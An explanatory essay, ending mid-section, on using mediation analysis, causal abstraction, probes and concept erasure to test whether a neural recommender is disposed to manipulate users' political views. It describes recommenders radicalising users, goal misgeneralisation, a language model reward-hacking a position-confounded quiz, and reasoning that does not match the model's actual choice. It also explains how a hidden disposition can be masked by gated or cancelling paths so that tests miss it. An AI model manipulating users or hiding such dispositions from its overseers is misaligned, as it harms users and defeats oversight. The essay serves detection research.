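# Using mediation analysis and causal abstraction to test whether a neural network lacks a disposition

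## Why check a trained network for a disposition its objective does not reward?

A content recommender is a program that chooses which posts, articles or videos a person sees next. Many recommenders are neural networks, which are large numerical functions. An automatic procedure adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs score well on a training objective, such as the number of clicks. A recommender can get clicks by matching what a user already likes, or by changing the user, for example by showing items that make the user's political views more extreme and the user's clicks easier to predict. Designers who want a recommender to match users' tastes without manipulating them will treat the user's political views as a protected variable, a quantity that the network's decisions are not supposed to use or aim to influence. They want the network to have no disposition to choose items partly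 because of their predicted effect on those views. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and it can exist even if those conditions never arise.

Designers can write an objective that does not reward such influence, but that does not establish that the trained network lacks the disposition. One way to check is to look inside the network. Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a given intermediate variable. Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simpler causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a network. Both are worth using here only if an objective that does not reward influence can still produce a network with the disposition.

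### Taking the reward away

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the decision, the utility (the quantity that training maximises) and the other relevant variables, and its arrows represent causal influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes a diagram of a recommender system in which the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions.

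The diagram makes it possible to say precisely when influencing a variable is useful. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, $U$ is the utility, and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is whatever the system observes when it makes its decision $D$. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have under some decision $d$ while the actual decision stayed the same. If shifting the user's opinions alone, with the posts unchanged, would change the expected clicks, then opinions are a means of getting clicks. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram permits such an incentive, meaning that some choice of numbers produces one, exactly when it contains a directed path (a chain of arrows pointing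 the same way) from the decision through $X$ to the utility. If there is no such path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is.

The obvious remedy is to cut the path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, gave a general recipe for doing so. They had in mind variables for which nobody can easily write down a good reward and which deliberate action can easily damage, and they named political beliefs as a possible example. Their path-specific objective scores an action as if the protected variable had followed its course under a default action. Write $a$ for the candidate action, $\bar a$ for the default and $Z$ for the protected variable. The score of $a$ is then, up to a constant,

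$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the utility when everything except $Z$ responds to $a$, while $Z$ takes the values it would have had under $\bar a$.

For example, suppose a neutral article has a 0.30 chance of a click now and doesn't change the user's views, so the next session also brings 0.30 expected clicks. A partisan clip has a 0.25 chance of a click now, but it shifts the user's views so that the next session brings 0.50. The clip has the higher expected total, 0.75 clicks compared with 0.60 for the article. If the neutral article is the default action, however, the next session counts as 0.30 whichever item the system shows, so the clip scores 0.55 and the article still scores 0.60.

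The path-specific objective removes the reward for influencing the variable but leaves the system free to respond to it. In a toy problem from the same paper, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1 or by a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path, unless the person ends up in the river by accident, in which case it takes the short one. Similarly, the objective allows a recommender to take a user's current politics into account. Finding that a network uses the user's current views therefore does not show that it chooses items for their effect on those views.

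### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a simulation that David Krueger and others had built in 2020. It contained ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks recommended articles and earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in the types of article they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. The experimenters did not want the networks to try to influence users' preferences, but accepted attempts to influence their loyalty to the platform. They then changed the score used to select which networks survived, computing it with default preferences instead of the actual ones. They tried three defaults: preferences frozen at their starting values, preferences simulated under random recommendations, and preferences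 that drifted by a simple fixed rule.

Over 100 random seeds, all three versions left users' preferences closer to where they started than ordinary training did. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before. Preferences still drifted, however. Even completely random recommendations moved them, because the simulated users came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender moves preferences faster because it keeps showing the same topics.

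Some of that residual drift must be a side effect of good recommendations in a setting where exposure increases interest. Some could in principle come from networks that still favoured items that shift preferences. The experiment measured how far users' preferences moved, so it cannot separate these two causes or show whether the networks had that disposition.

### How far the guarantee reaches

A policy optimal for the modified objective provably has no instrumental control incentive on the protected variable if the causal model is right. Designers must decide which variables exist and which arrows connect them, and they must observe the protected variable at least in part, which is hard for beliefs. If their diagram omits the user's distrust of newspapers, for example, and some items raise both that distrust and later clicks, the objective still rewards the distrust. Estimating the default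 course is also difficult. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

The guarantee also permits side effects. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) distinguish these from intended effects using the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, since knowing that it would burn anyway would not have changed his decision. Their graphical criterion for intention is identical to the one for control incentives. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone may still do so if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to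 be radicalising. For this reason, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adopts a broader, more conservative definition of influence incentives that includes influence the narrower definition would class as accidental.

Another loophole does concern the disposition itself: the modified objective neither rewards nor penalises influence on the user's views. If the invented numbers were changed so that the partisan clip also had a 0.30 chance of a click now, both items would score 0.60. A policy that settled every such tie in favour of the item that moves the user's views would then be exactly optimal.

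### From the objective to the trained network

Real training does not produce a policy that is optimal for its objective in every situation, and developers who use such incentive arguments acknowledge this. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the same criterion to agents built on language models. They trained each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, so that no path led from the action to later rewards. They stated that the method removes the training incentive for a behaviour but does not guarantee that the resulting policy lacks it.

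Imperfect optimisation is the simplest reason a network might have a disposition its objective does not reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) considered an intended goal and a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for the same behaviour in most training situations. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals, and let $\varepsilon$ be the shortfall from the optimal average return that training tolerates, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may stop at that policy. In experiments with a simulated mouse in mazes, standard training kept producing policies that pursued the wrong goal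 in two of three environments until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished the goals. In the third environment, 1% was enough to prevent this.

Proxies can also be easier to learn than the real goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expected learned proxies to rely on simpler features or to offer more frequent reward. In the recommender, items that inflame political opinion may also be the ones people click today. If so, a network that learned to rank items by how much they inflame the user would score well even under the path-specific objective, which rewards today's clicks regardless of how the network chooses items.

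A network can also retain dispositions from earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then retrained copies of them to reach a different object. They offered 108 such agents a choice between two objects in each of 276 new environments. After retraining, agents still favoured features of their first goal, including features that the second goal lacked. The networks were small, each agent had a single random seed, and a predictive model that ignored the order of the training stages did nearly as well as the full model, so I would not rely on the size of the effect. But the same thing could happen to a recommender that a company trained on raw clicks for years and then switched to a path-specific objective.

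The last reason is that a goal can fit all the training data and still be the wrong one. This leads to goal misgeneralisation, in which the network keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal nobody intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

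Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. On test questions with shuffled options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 0.82 to 0.31, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some larger models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, were mostly unaffected. Further training on shuffled questions corrected the problem unevenly. Two of the retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. The study shows that correct rewards can teach the wrong rule, but because the confound was deliberately crude, it provides little evidence of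 how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Why behaviour may not settle the matter

In both of these cases, researchers caught the fault by moving the coin or shuffling the options and watching how the network behaved. That works when they already suspect the right feature and can vary it. But they can't reset a real user's political views and run the month again, and those views also drift under a harmless recommender. If an item both suits the user and shifts the user's views, researchers can't tell from the recommendation alone which property led the network to choose it.

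*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the goals diverge badly outside those distributions, a training method that does not favour one agent over another when both are equally capable in training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The result does not establish how likely this is. But it does mean that perfect behaviour in training cannot by itself rule out the wrong goal, and that further behavioural tests help only if they include situations where the two goals call for different behaviour.

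Asking a model to write out its reasoning does not solve this problem. In the option-A study, the trained Qwen2.5-3B model's written reasoning was a poor guide to what determined its choice. An AI judge found that the model reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then selected a wrong option on about 66% of test questions. Under a stricter check that only compared numbers, the figure was 19%.

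The alternative is to examine the network's computation. A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and a pattern of activations that carries information about a variable is a representation of that variable. Most language models are transformers, which keep a separate list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment. Each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Within the layers, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the numbers at each position separately.

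An intervention on a causal model, written $do(X=x)$, sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Researchers can do the same to a network by overwriting an activation during a run and letting the later layers compute from the new value. In the recommender, they could overwrite the activations that appear to carry the predicted change in a user's views and check whether the ranking of items changes.

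## What does it mean for a decision not to depend on a represented variable?

Suppose researchers overwrite those activations and the recommender's ranking stays the same. Saying that the decision "does not depend" on the predicted change in the user's views could then mean several things, one of which is compatible with a network that pushes every user towards an extreme.

### Current views and forecast changes

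A recommender's activations can represent both a user's current political views and a forecast of how those views would change if the recommender showed the user a particular item.

Everitt and colleagues define what it is to use a variable's value. A policy responds to $X$ if there is some intervention $do(X=x)$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the background factors for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon),$$

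meaning that setting $X$ to $x$ changes the decision. Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race influences which high school an applicant attended, and the school influences later grades, so a predictor that sees the school can have an incentive to respond to race even if nobody tells it the applicant's race. The predictor obviously has no incentive to change anybody's race.

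A control incentive, by contrast, concerns how the decision affects $X$ and how $X$ then affects the utility. These effects occur outside the network. The corresponding effect inside the network is how a forecast of $X$, computed for a candidate item, changes that item's score. Only dependence on this forecast matches a disposition to influence the user's views. Even that isn't conclusive evidence of manipulation, because a network that lowers the scores of items it predicts will shift people's views also depends on the forecast. Researchers have to check the direction of the effect as well as whether it exists.

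The two quantities are hard to separate because the forecast normally depends on current views. The same clip will shift the views of a centrist and a committed partisan by different amounts. Overwriting the representation of current views therefore also changes the forecast, so researchers need a way to measure the part of the effect that passes through the forecast.

### Four states a network can be in

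Let $z$ be the forecast for an item, with $z=1$ for a shift to the right and $z=-1$ for a shift to the left. Let $D$ be the item's score, and let $s$ be everything other than $z$ that goes into the score.

| State of the network | Toy rule for the score | Change in $D$ when $z$ goes from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ not represented | $D=s$ | No activation to change |
| $z$ represented but unused | $D=s$, plus a spare activation equal to $z$ | 0 |
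| $z$ used on some inputs only | $D=s+gz$, where $g$ is 0 or 1 | 2 where $g=1$, otherwise 0 |
| $z$ used along paths that cancel | $D=s+m_1+m_2$, with $m_1=z$ and $m_2=-z$ | 0 |

A network that doesn't represent $z$ may still shift political views as a side effect, for example by ranking items by how angry they make people. Researchers would then have to study anger instead of $z$.

The opposite mistake is to take the fact that a network represents a variable as proof that it uses that variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) warn in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without the network using it. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks partly from which newspaper an article came from will also carry much information about the article's slant, and so about $z$.

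The gated rule $D=s+gz$ is the easiest to miss. If $g$ equals 1 only for people who joined this week, a test on long-standing users will not detect the dependence on $z$, however many of them it includes.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers who look for such effects in networks mostly use definitions from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001), which Pearl wrote with patients and job applicants in mind. In one of his examples, a drug acts on a disease and also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which itself affects the disease or alters the effect of the drug. Here $X$ is the cause (the drug), $M$ is the mediator (the aspirin) and $Y$ is the outcome (recovery). The cause changes from a reference value $x^*$ to a new value $x$. $Y_x$ and $M_x$ are the values $Y$ and $M$ would have if someone set $X$ to $x$.

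The total effect is the difference the drug makes when everything else responds as it normally would:

$$TE=Y_x-Y_{x^*}.$$

For the natural direct effect, the patient receives the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it:

$$NDE=Y_{x,\,M_{x^*}}-Y_{x^*}.$$

For the natural indirect effect, the patient doesn't receive the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken with it:

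$$NIE=Y_{x^*,\,M_x}-Y_{x^*}.$$

Terms such as $Y_{x^*,M_x}$ are nested counterfactuals, because the answer to one "what if" question (how much aspirin would he have taken?) is an input to another. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls them "cross-world" because they combine a treatment from one hypothetical world with a mediator from another. The effects here are for one patient, and averaging them over patients gives the average effects.

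One might expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total. In a linear model they do, but in general they don't, and this matters for anyone who relies on a null result. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing for him. Giving him the drug makes him recover, so the total effect is 1. If he gets the drug but keeps to his untreated aspirin level of zero, he doesn't recover, so the natural direct effect is 0. If he gets aspirin but no drug, he doesn't recover either, so the natural indirect effect is also 0. Pearl's general relation is

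$$TE(x,x^*)=NDE(x,x^*)-NIE(x^*,x),$$

where the last term is the indirect effect of going back from $x$ to $x^*$. Here that means starting with the treated patient and taking away his aspirin, which costs him his recovery, an effect of −1. The total is then $0-(-1)=1$, as it should be. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, distinguishes a "sufficient" indirect effect, measured from the untreated state, from a "necessary" one, measured from the treated state. A mediator can have none of the former and still be indispensable. A network's forecast could behave like the aspirin, changing the score only in combination with something else in the input, so researchers should measure its effect in both directions.

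Sometimes even a single mediator is too coarse. Suppose a recommender uses a person's browsing history $H$ to compute an estimate $V$ of current views. It then computes a forecast $F$ from $H$ and $V$, and a score $Y$ from $V$ and $F$. Designers are happy for $V$ to affect the score directly, but they want to know how much it affects the score by way of the forecast. Pearl's path-specific effect answers this by sending the new value along the chosen path and the old value along every other. When the history changes from $h^*$ to $h$, the effect along the path from history to current views to forecast to score is

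$$Y\big(V_{h^*},\,F(h^*,V_h)\big)-Y_{h^*}.$$

The forecast receives the new estimate of the user's views, while the score receives the old one.

### Running the same network twice

Such quantities are hard to measure in people. Nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating that patient. Measuring natural effects directly would therefore require testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely feasible, so researchers estimate the averages using assumptions about which variables are independent. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains that data generally cannot identify some path-specific effects without stronger assumptions, because one variable ($V$ in the formula above) would have to behave as if the treatment took two values at once.

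A trained network removes this obstacle because, as Vig and colleagues point out, researchers can produce its output on the same input under any intervention they like. To compute a natural indirect effect, they run the network on $x$ and save the mediator's activations. They then run it on $x^*$ twice, first normally and then with the saved activations written in, and subtract the first output from the second. For the path-specific effect, they pass one copy of $V$ to the forecast and a different copy to the score. If they hold fixed any random numbers the system draws, the answer is exact, apart from rounding, for that pair of inputs and that mediator.

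Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. Given the words "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she" as the next word, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured each effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was $13.1/0.14-1$, or about 92.6. To measure a single neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave that neuron the value it has for "man". The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. This surprised them because the model is non-linear, and it isn't guaranteed for other behaviours or networks.

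Choosing the mediator is now harder than estimating the effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the candidates, which include a whole layer, an attention head, a single neuron, a group of neurons, and a direction that combines many neurons in different proportions. A layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ groups of neurons and infinitely many directions. If the network spreads its forecast over forty neurons and researchers overwrite one, they can conclude little about the forecast from a small effect. If they instead replace the entire residual stream at some layer, at every position in the text, they copy over everything the network has computed about the other input, so they recover the total effect and learn nothing about the forecast in particular.

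The value that researchers write into the mediator also matters. Mueller and colleagues' formula for an indirect effect is more permissive than Pearl's because it compares the normal run with a run in which the mediator takes any alternative value, such as its value on another input, an average over many inputs, or zero. Only a value from another input gives Pearl's natural indirect effect. The activation may never be zero in normal use, in which case the network's response to zero may reveal little about how the network normally works.

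### An average of zero

Now let $s$ stand for the user's own leaning, 1 for right and −1 for left, with equal numbers of each. Suppose the network scores items by the rule

$$D=s\cdot z.$$

For a right-leaning user, changing $z$ from −1 to 1 moves the score from −1 to 1, a change of 2. For a left-leaning user, the score moves from 1 to −1, a change of −2. The average effect of the forecast is zero, yet the network favours whatever will push each user further in the direction they already lean, which is the behaviour the designers feared.

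The zero depends on the mix of users as well as on the network. If 70% of them leaned right, the average would be $0.7\times2-0.3\times2=0.8$, although the network would treat each person as before. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected to average effects because they vary with how common the background conditions are. Weinberger quotes him as saying that the average effect "is a sorry excuse for a causal concept". That is too harsh for a drug trial, where the average is often all that anyone can learn. With a network, however, researchers can see the effect on each input before they average, so they have little reason to look only at the mean. Averaging the absolute values of the effects gives 2 in this example, which shows the dependence.

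### Paths that cancel

Averaging sizes does not help with the rule from the last row of the table,

$$D=s+m_1+m_2,\qquad m_1=z,\quad m_2=-z.$$

When $z=-1$, we have $m_1=-1$, $m_2=1$ and a score of $D=s$. Giving $m_1$ alone the value it would have at $z=1$ raises the score to $s+2$. Doing the same for $m_2$ alone lowers it to $s-2$. Changing $z$ to 1 changes both mediators, and the score stays at $s$. The path-specific effects are therefore 2 and −2, and the total effect is zero for every user.

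Weinberger distinguishes this from averaging. His main example, which goes back to Germund Hesslow in the 1970s, is a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Some philosophers explained the pill's double role by saying that it raises the risk in some women and lowers it in others. On Weinberger's account, both paths can operate in the same woman. The effect along a path is the change that would follow if the cause acted through that path alone, and it can be large even when the net effect is zero.

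By the definition of responding that Everitt and colleagues use, the decision does not depend on $z$, because no intervention on $z$ changes $D$ in any setting. A description of how the network computes its score would still have to include $z$ twice. The definition in terms of the decision seems the right one for finding out whether a network manipulates its users, because if the cancellation holds on every input, the forecast never changes which item a user sees.

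The two paths may not cancel on every input. Suppose that $z$ can also take the value 2, for an unusually strong shift, and that $m_2$ cannot go below −1. The paths still cancel at $z=-1$ and $z=1$, but at $z=2$ the score is $s+2-1=s+1$, so the forecast affects the score. Further training that weakened $m_2$ would also break the cancellation. Finding two large, opposed path-specific effects should therefore lower researchers' confidence that a total effect of zero will hold on inputs they have not tried. This concern does not apply to a network that does not use $z$ at all, because its zero effect does not depend on cancellation.

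### Three strengths of claim

Write $u$ for everything about an input other than $z$, and $\Delta(u)$ for the change in the decision when $z$ goes from −1 to 1. A researcher who reports "no effect" could be making any of these claims, from weakest to strongest:

- The average of $\Delta(u)$ over the tested inputs is zero.
- $\Delta(u)=0$ for each tested input.
- $\Delta(u)=0$ for every input the network could ever receive.

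Each claim follows from the one below it but does not imply it. Under the rule $D=s\cdot z$, $z$ has an average effect of zero but affects everyone's decision. Under the gated rule $D=s+gz$, $z$ has no effect on any tested input if the test leaves out the cases where $g=1$. Even if the test includes them, the average effect can be tiny. When one user in 10,000 has $g=1$, it is $2/10{,}000=0.0002$, which a researcher could easily put down to rounding. If $z$ has more than two possible values, the strongest claim has to cover every pair of them. It is then equivalent to saying that the decision does not respond to $z$ in Everitt and colleagues' sense, which covers every intervention and every setting.

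That claim covers all inputs. Claims also differ in whether they cover one part of a network or all of it. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) uses "best-case transparency" for the ability to pick out a piece of a model, such as one attention head, and understand what it does. "Worst-case transparency" is the ability to answer questions about the entire model, such as whether a certain property exists anywhere in it. The claim that a particular head ignores the forecast is best-case, but designers who want to rule out manipulation need the worst-case claim that no part of the recommender turns the forecast into a preference for some items.

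The two gaps are closely related. If researchers could show from the weights that no route leads from $z$ to the decision, they would know that no input can produce an effect, including inputs they could never have thought to try. Hubinger stresses that people would recognise some of the most important properties on sight but have no input that brings them out. He also warns that understanding most of the parts may not be enough, since a dangerous property could lie in the remaining parts or in how the understood parts interact. The cancelling paths are a small example of such an interaction, because nobody can tell from $m_1$ or $m_2$ alone what changing $z$ will do to the score.

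### Masks, finks and ablation

Philosophers have an older version of this problem, about what it takes for a thing to have a disposition that it isn't showing. In 1994, C. B. Martin refuted the simplest answer, that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck, with an imaginary device called the electro-fink. The device is connected to a dead wire and makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it, so the wire would conduct if touched even though it is dead until then. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead when touched. A fink creates or removes a disposition at the moment of testing. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) adds a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it if anyone strikes it. The glass is as fragile as the others from the same production line, but it wouldn't break if struck.

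*Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) distinguishes finks from masks, which it calls antidotes, by what happens to the disposition's causal basis, the property that would join with the stimulus to produce the response. A fink removes the basis, whereas a mask leaves it alone and interferes with the other conditions it needs. In Bird's example, an antidote may leave a poison unchanged but alter the body's physiology so that the poison can't kill. Similarly, packing material protects a glass without making it any less fragile.

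The weights are the natural candidate for the causal basis of a trained network's dispositions. If they stay fixed while the network runs, a test input cannot remove a disposition, so there is no fink in the strict sense. A system that keeps learning from its users could be finkish, because the test itself might change the weights. Masks are possible in either kind of system. For example, when $g=0$ in the gated rule, the path from the forecast to the score still exists, but the forecast has no effect on the score through it.

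An ablation is an interference that researchers introduce. Zeroing an activation during one run leaves the weights intact and resembles a mask, because it blocks a process that would otherwise have led from the stimulus to the response. Deleting the weights that produce the activation removes part of the disposition's basis, as a reverse-running electro-fink does. The line between masks and finks is not sharp. Bird describes an irascible man who keeps himself from getting angry, and suggests that taking a fast-acting drug to alter his mood would be a fink, while biting his tongue would be a mask. With either kind of ablation, researchers observe an altered network and have to infer what is true of the intact one.

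That inference is fairly safe when an ablation makes a known behaviour disappear, since the component was evidently involved in it. It can fail in two other cases. An ablation can create a dependence, as the electro-fink does with the dead wire. Setting $m_2$ to zero in the cancelling rule leaves $D=s+z$, so the altered network responds to the forecast although the intact one does not. An ablation can also leave an existing dependence in place, which makes it look as if there was none. Lewis imagines a glass that, when struck, loses one basis for fragility and at once gains another, so that it breaks anyway. Something similar happens in networks through self-repair, when later components compensate for the removal of an earlier one. The ranking then stays the same even though the intact network used the ablated component to produce it.

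The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reports an unsettled dispute about whether a mask can be part of the thing whose disposition it masks. Sungho Choi holds that a glass isn't fragile if something in its own make-up would stop it from breaking, and several other philosophers disagree. On Choi's view, a network with perfectly cancelling paths has no disposition to act on the forecast. His opponents could say that it has one and that another part of the network masks it. Lewis suspected that disagreements about masks might only be about how to describe dispositions, since one can always include the absence of the mask in the description.

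For a network, the most useful step is to write down the conditions under which it is supposed to have the disposition. According to David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, a thing is disposed to act in a certain way under certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases that meet them. A network can therefore lack a disposition even if the strictest of the three claims is false of it. If the forecast changed the score only for one string of symbols that no user will ever type, few people would say that the recommender was disposed to manipulate its users. But the proportion depends on which cases one counts. If a gate lets the forecast affect the score only for new users, the forecast affects a tiny share of all decisions but every decision about someone who joined this week.

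## Can probes and concept erasure show that a represented variable is unused?

To test whether a recommender's ranking depends on its forecast $z$, researchers have to find $z$ in the activations, for example with a probe, and then change it or remove it, for example with concept erasure. If the ranking stays the same after erasure, the network may not use $z$. But the erasure may instead have removed only one of several copies of $z$, or missed a copy in a form that the probe cannot detect.

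### How a probe reads a variable

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the variable's value, save the activations $h$ at one layer, and fit the probe to predict the value from $h$. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b),$$

where $A$ and $b$ hold the numbers to be fitted and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For a variable with two values, this amounts to finding one direction in the space of activations and checking how far along it $h$ lies. A nonlinear probe has one or more extra layers in between. The usual measure of success is accuracy on inputs that the researchers kept out of the fitting. With a forecast there is an extra difficulty, because nobody knows what the network predicts. Researchers have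 to label the inputs with the shift in views that actually followed, or that a simulator produced.

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo's representations. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo cannot represent tags that the experimenters made up, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the second probe could memorise random tags so well, its high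 score on the real task was poor evidence about ELMo.

The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a language model's written reasoning will succeed in a patching experiment. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The paper's stricter control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperformed it. For the recommender, researchers could shuffle the forecast labels among articles from the same newspaper. A probe that had only learned to recognise the newspaper would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

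### What a failed probe rules out

Even a probe that beats its controls shows only that the variable is readable. A linear probe can also fail when the next layer could easily recover the variable. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a$ and $b$, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the forecast is $z=ab$. The averages of $a$ and $b$ are both 0 whether $z$ is 1 or −1, so a linear probe fitted in the usual way, to make its predicted probabilities as accurate as possible, will give both values of $z$ a probability of one half on every input. No linear rule can get more than three of the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ right. But the next layer can easily compute $z$, because $z=|a+b|-1$.

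A linear probe that does no better than chance doesn't show that a network cannot use the information, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and the probe is less expressive than they are. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) states that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information. This follows only if the class of probes is expressive enough relative to the network, as *LEACE* (2023) states.

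### Erasing a variable

The simplest erasure removes the one direction that a probe found. If $\hat w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

The original probe now gives the same output for every input. There is no guarantee about any other probe, including another linear one.

Iterative nullspace projection repeats the step. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe, remove every direction it uses, train a new probe on what remains, and continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value. Judging by the probes they trained, linear probes can then no longer recover the variable. They tested the method on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Before the removal, a linear probe could tell male-associated from female-associated words with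 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, a linear probe scored 49.3%, but a small nonlinear probe still scored 85.0%.

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, replaces the repeated training with a formula. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the variable. To make these averages equal, LEACE rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the variable, and then undoes the rescaling. Among all linear edits with the same guarantee, this one changes the activations least on average. To erase part of speech from one layer of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

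The theorem also implies that LEACE would change nothing in the example where $z=ab$, because the averages are already equal, so the next layer could still compute $z$.

LEACE's linear guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, so, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a linear probe at chance on that data is no evidence about new data. The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, not to subsets of it. Suppose users click on 80% of the items that shift their views and on 20% of the others, and some linear score in the activations averages 1 higher for clicked items than for unclicked ones. View-shifting items would then score 0.6 higher on average because users click on them more. LEACE makes the two averages equal. If the score still separates clicked from unclicked items by 1, view-shifting items must now score 0.6 lower than other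 items with the same click status. A linear probe trained only on clicked items can pick up that difference, and so can a later layer that responds differently to clicked and unclicked items.

He and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever the task and the protected variable are associated. Erasure over the whole dataset must then either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the variable linearly readable within at least one task group. In their chest X-ray experiment, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the protected variable was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. For a recommender, the forecast and the expected clicks are almost certain to be associated, so researchers should refit their probes within groups of items as well as on the whole set.

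### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by erasing it at some layer, letting the network finish its computation, and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced the method with BERT, using iterative projection to erase properties. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

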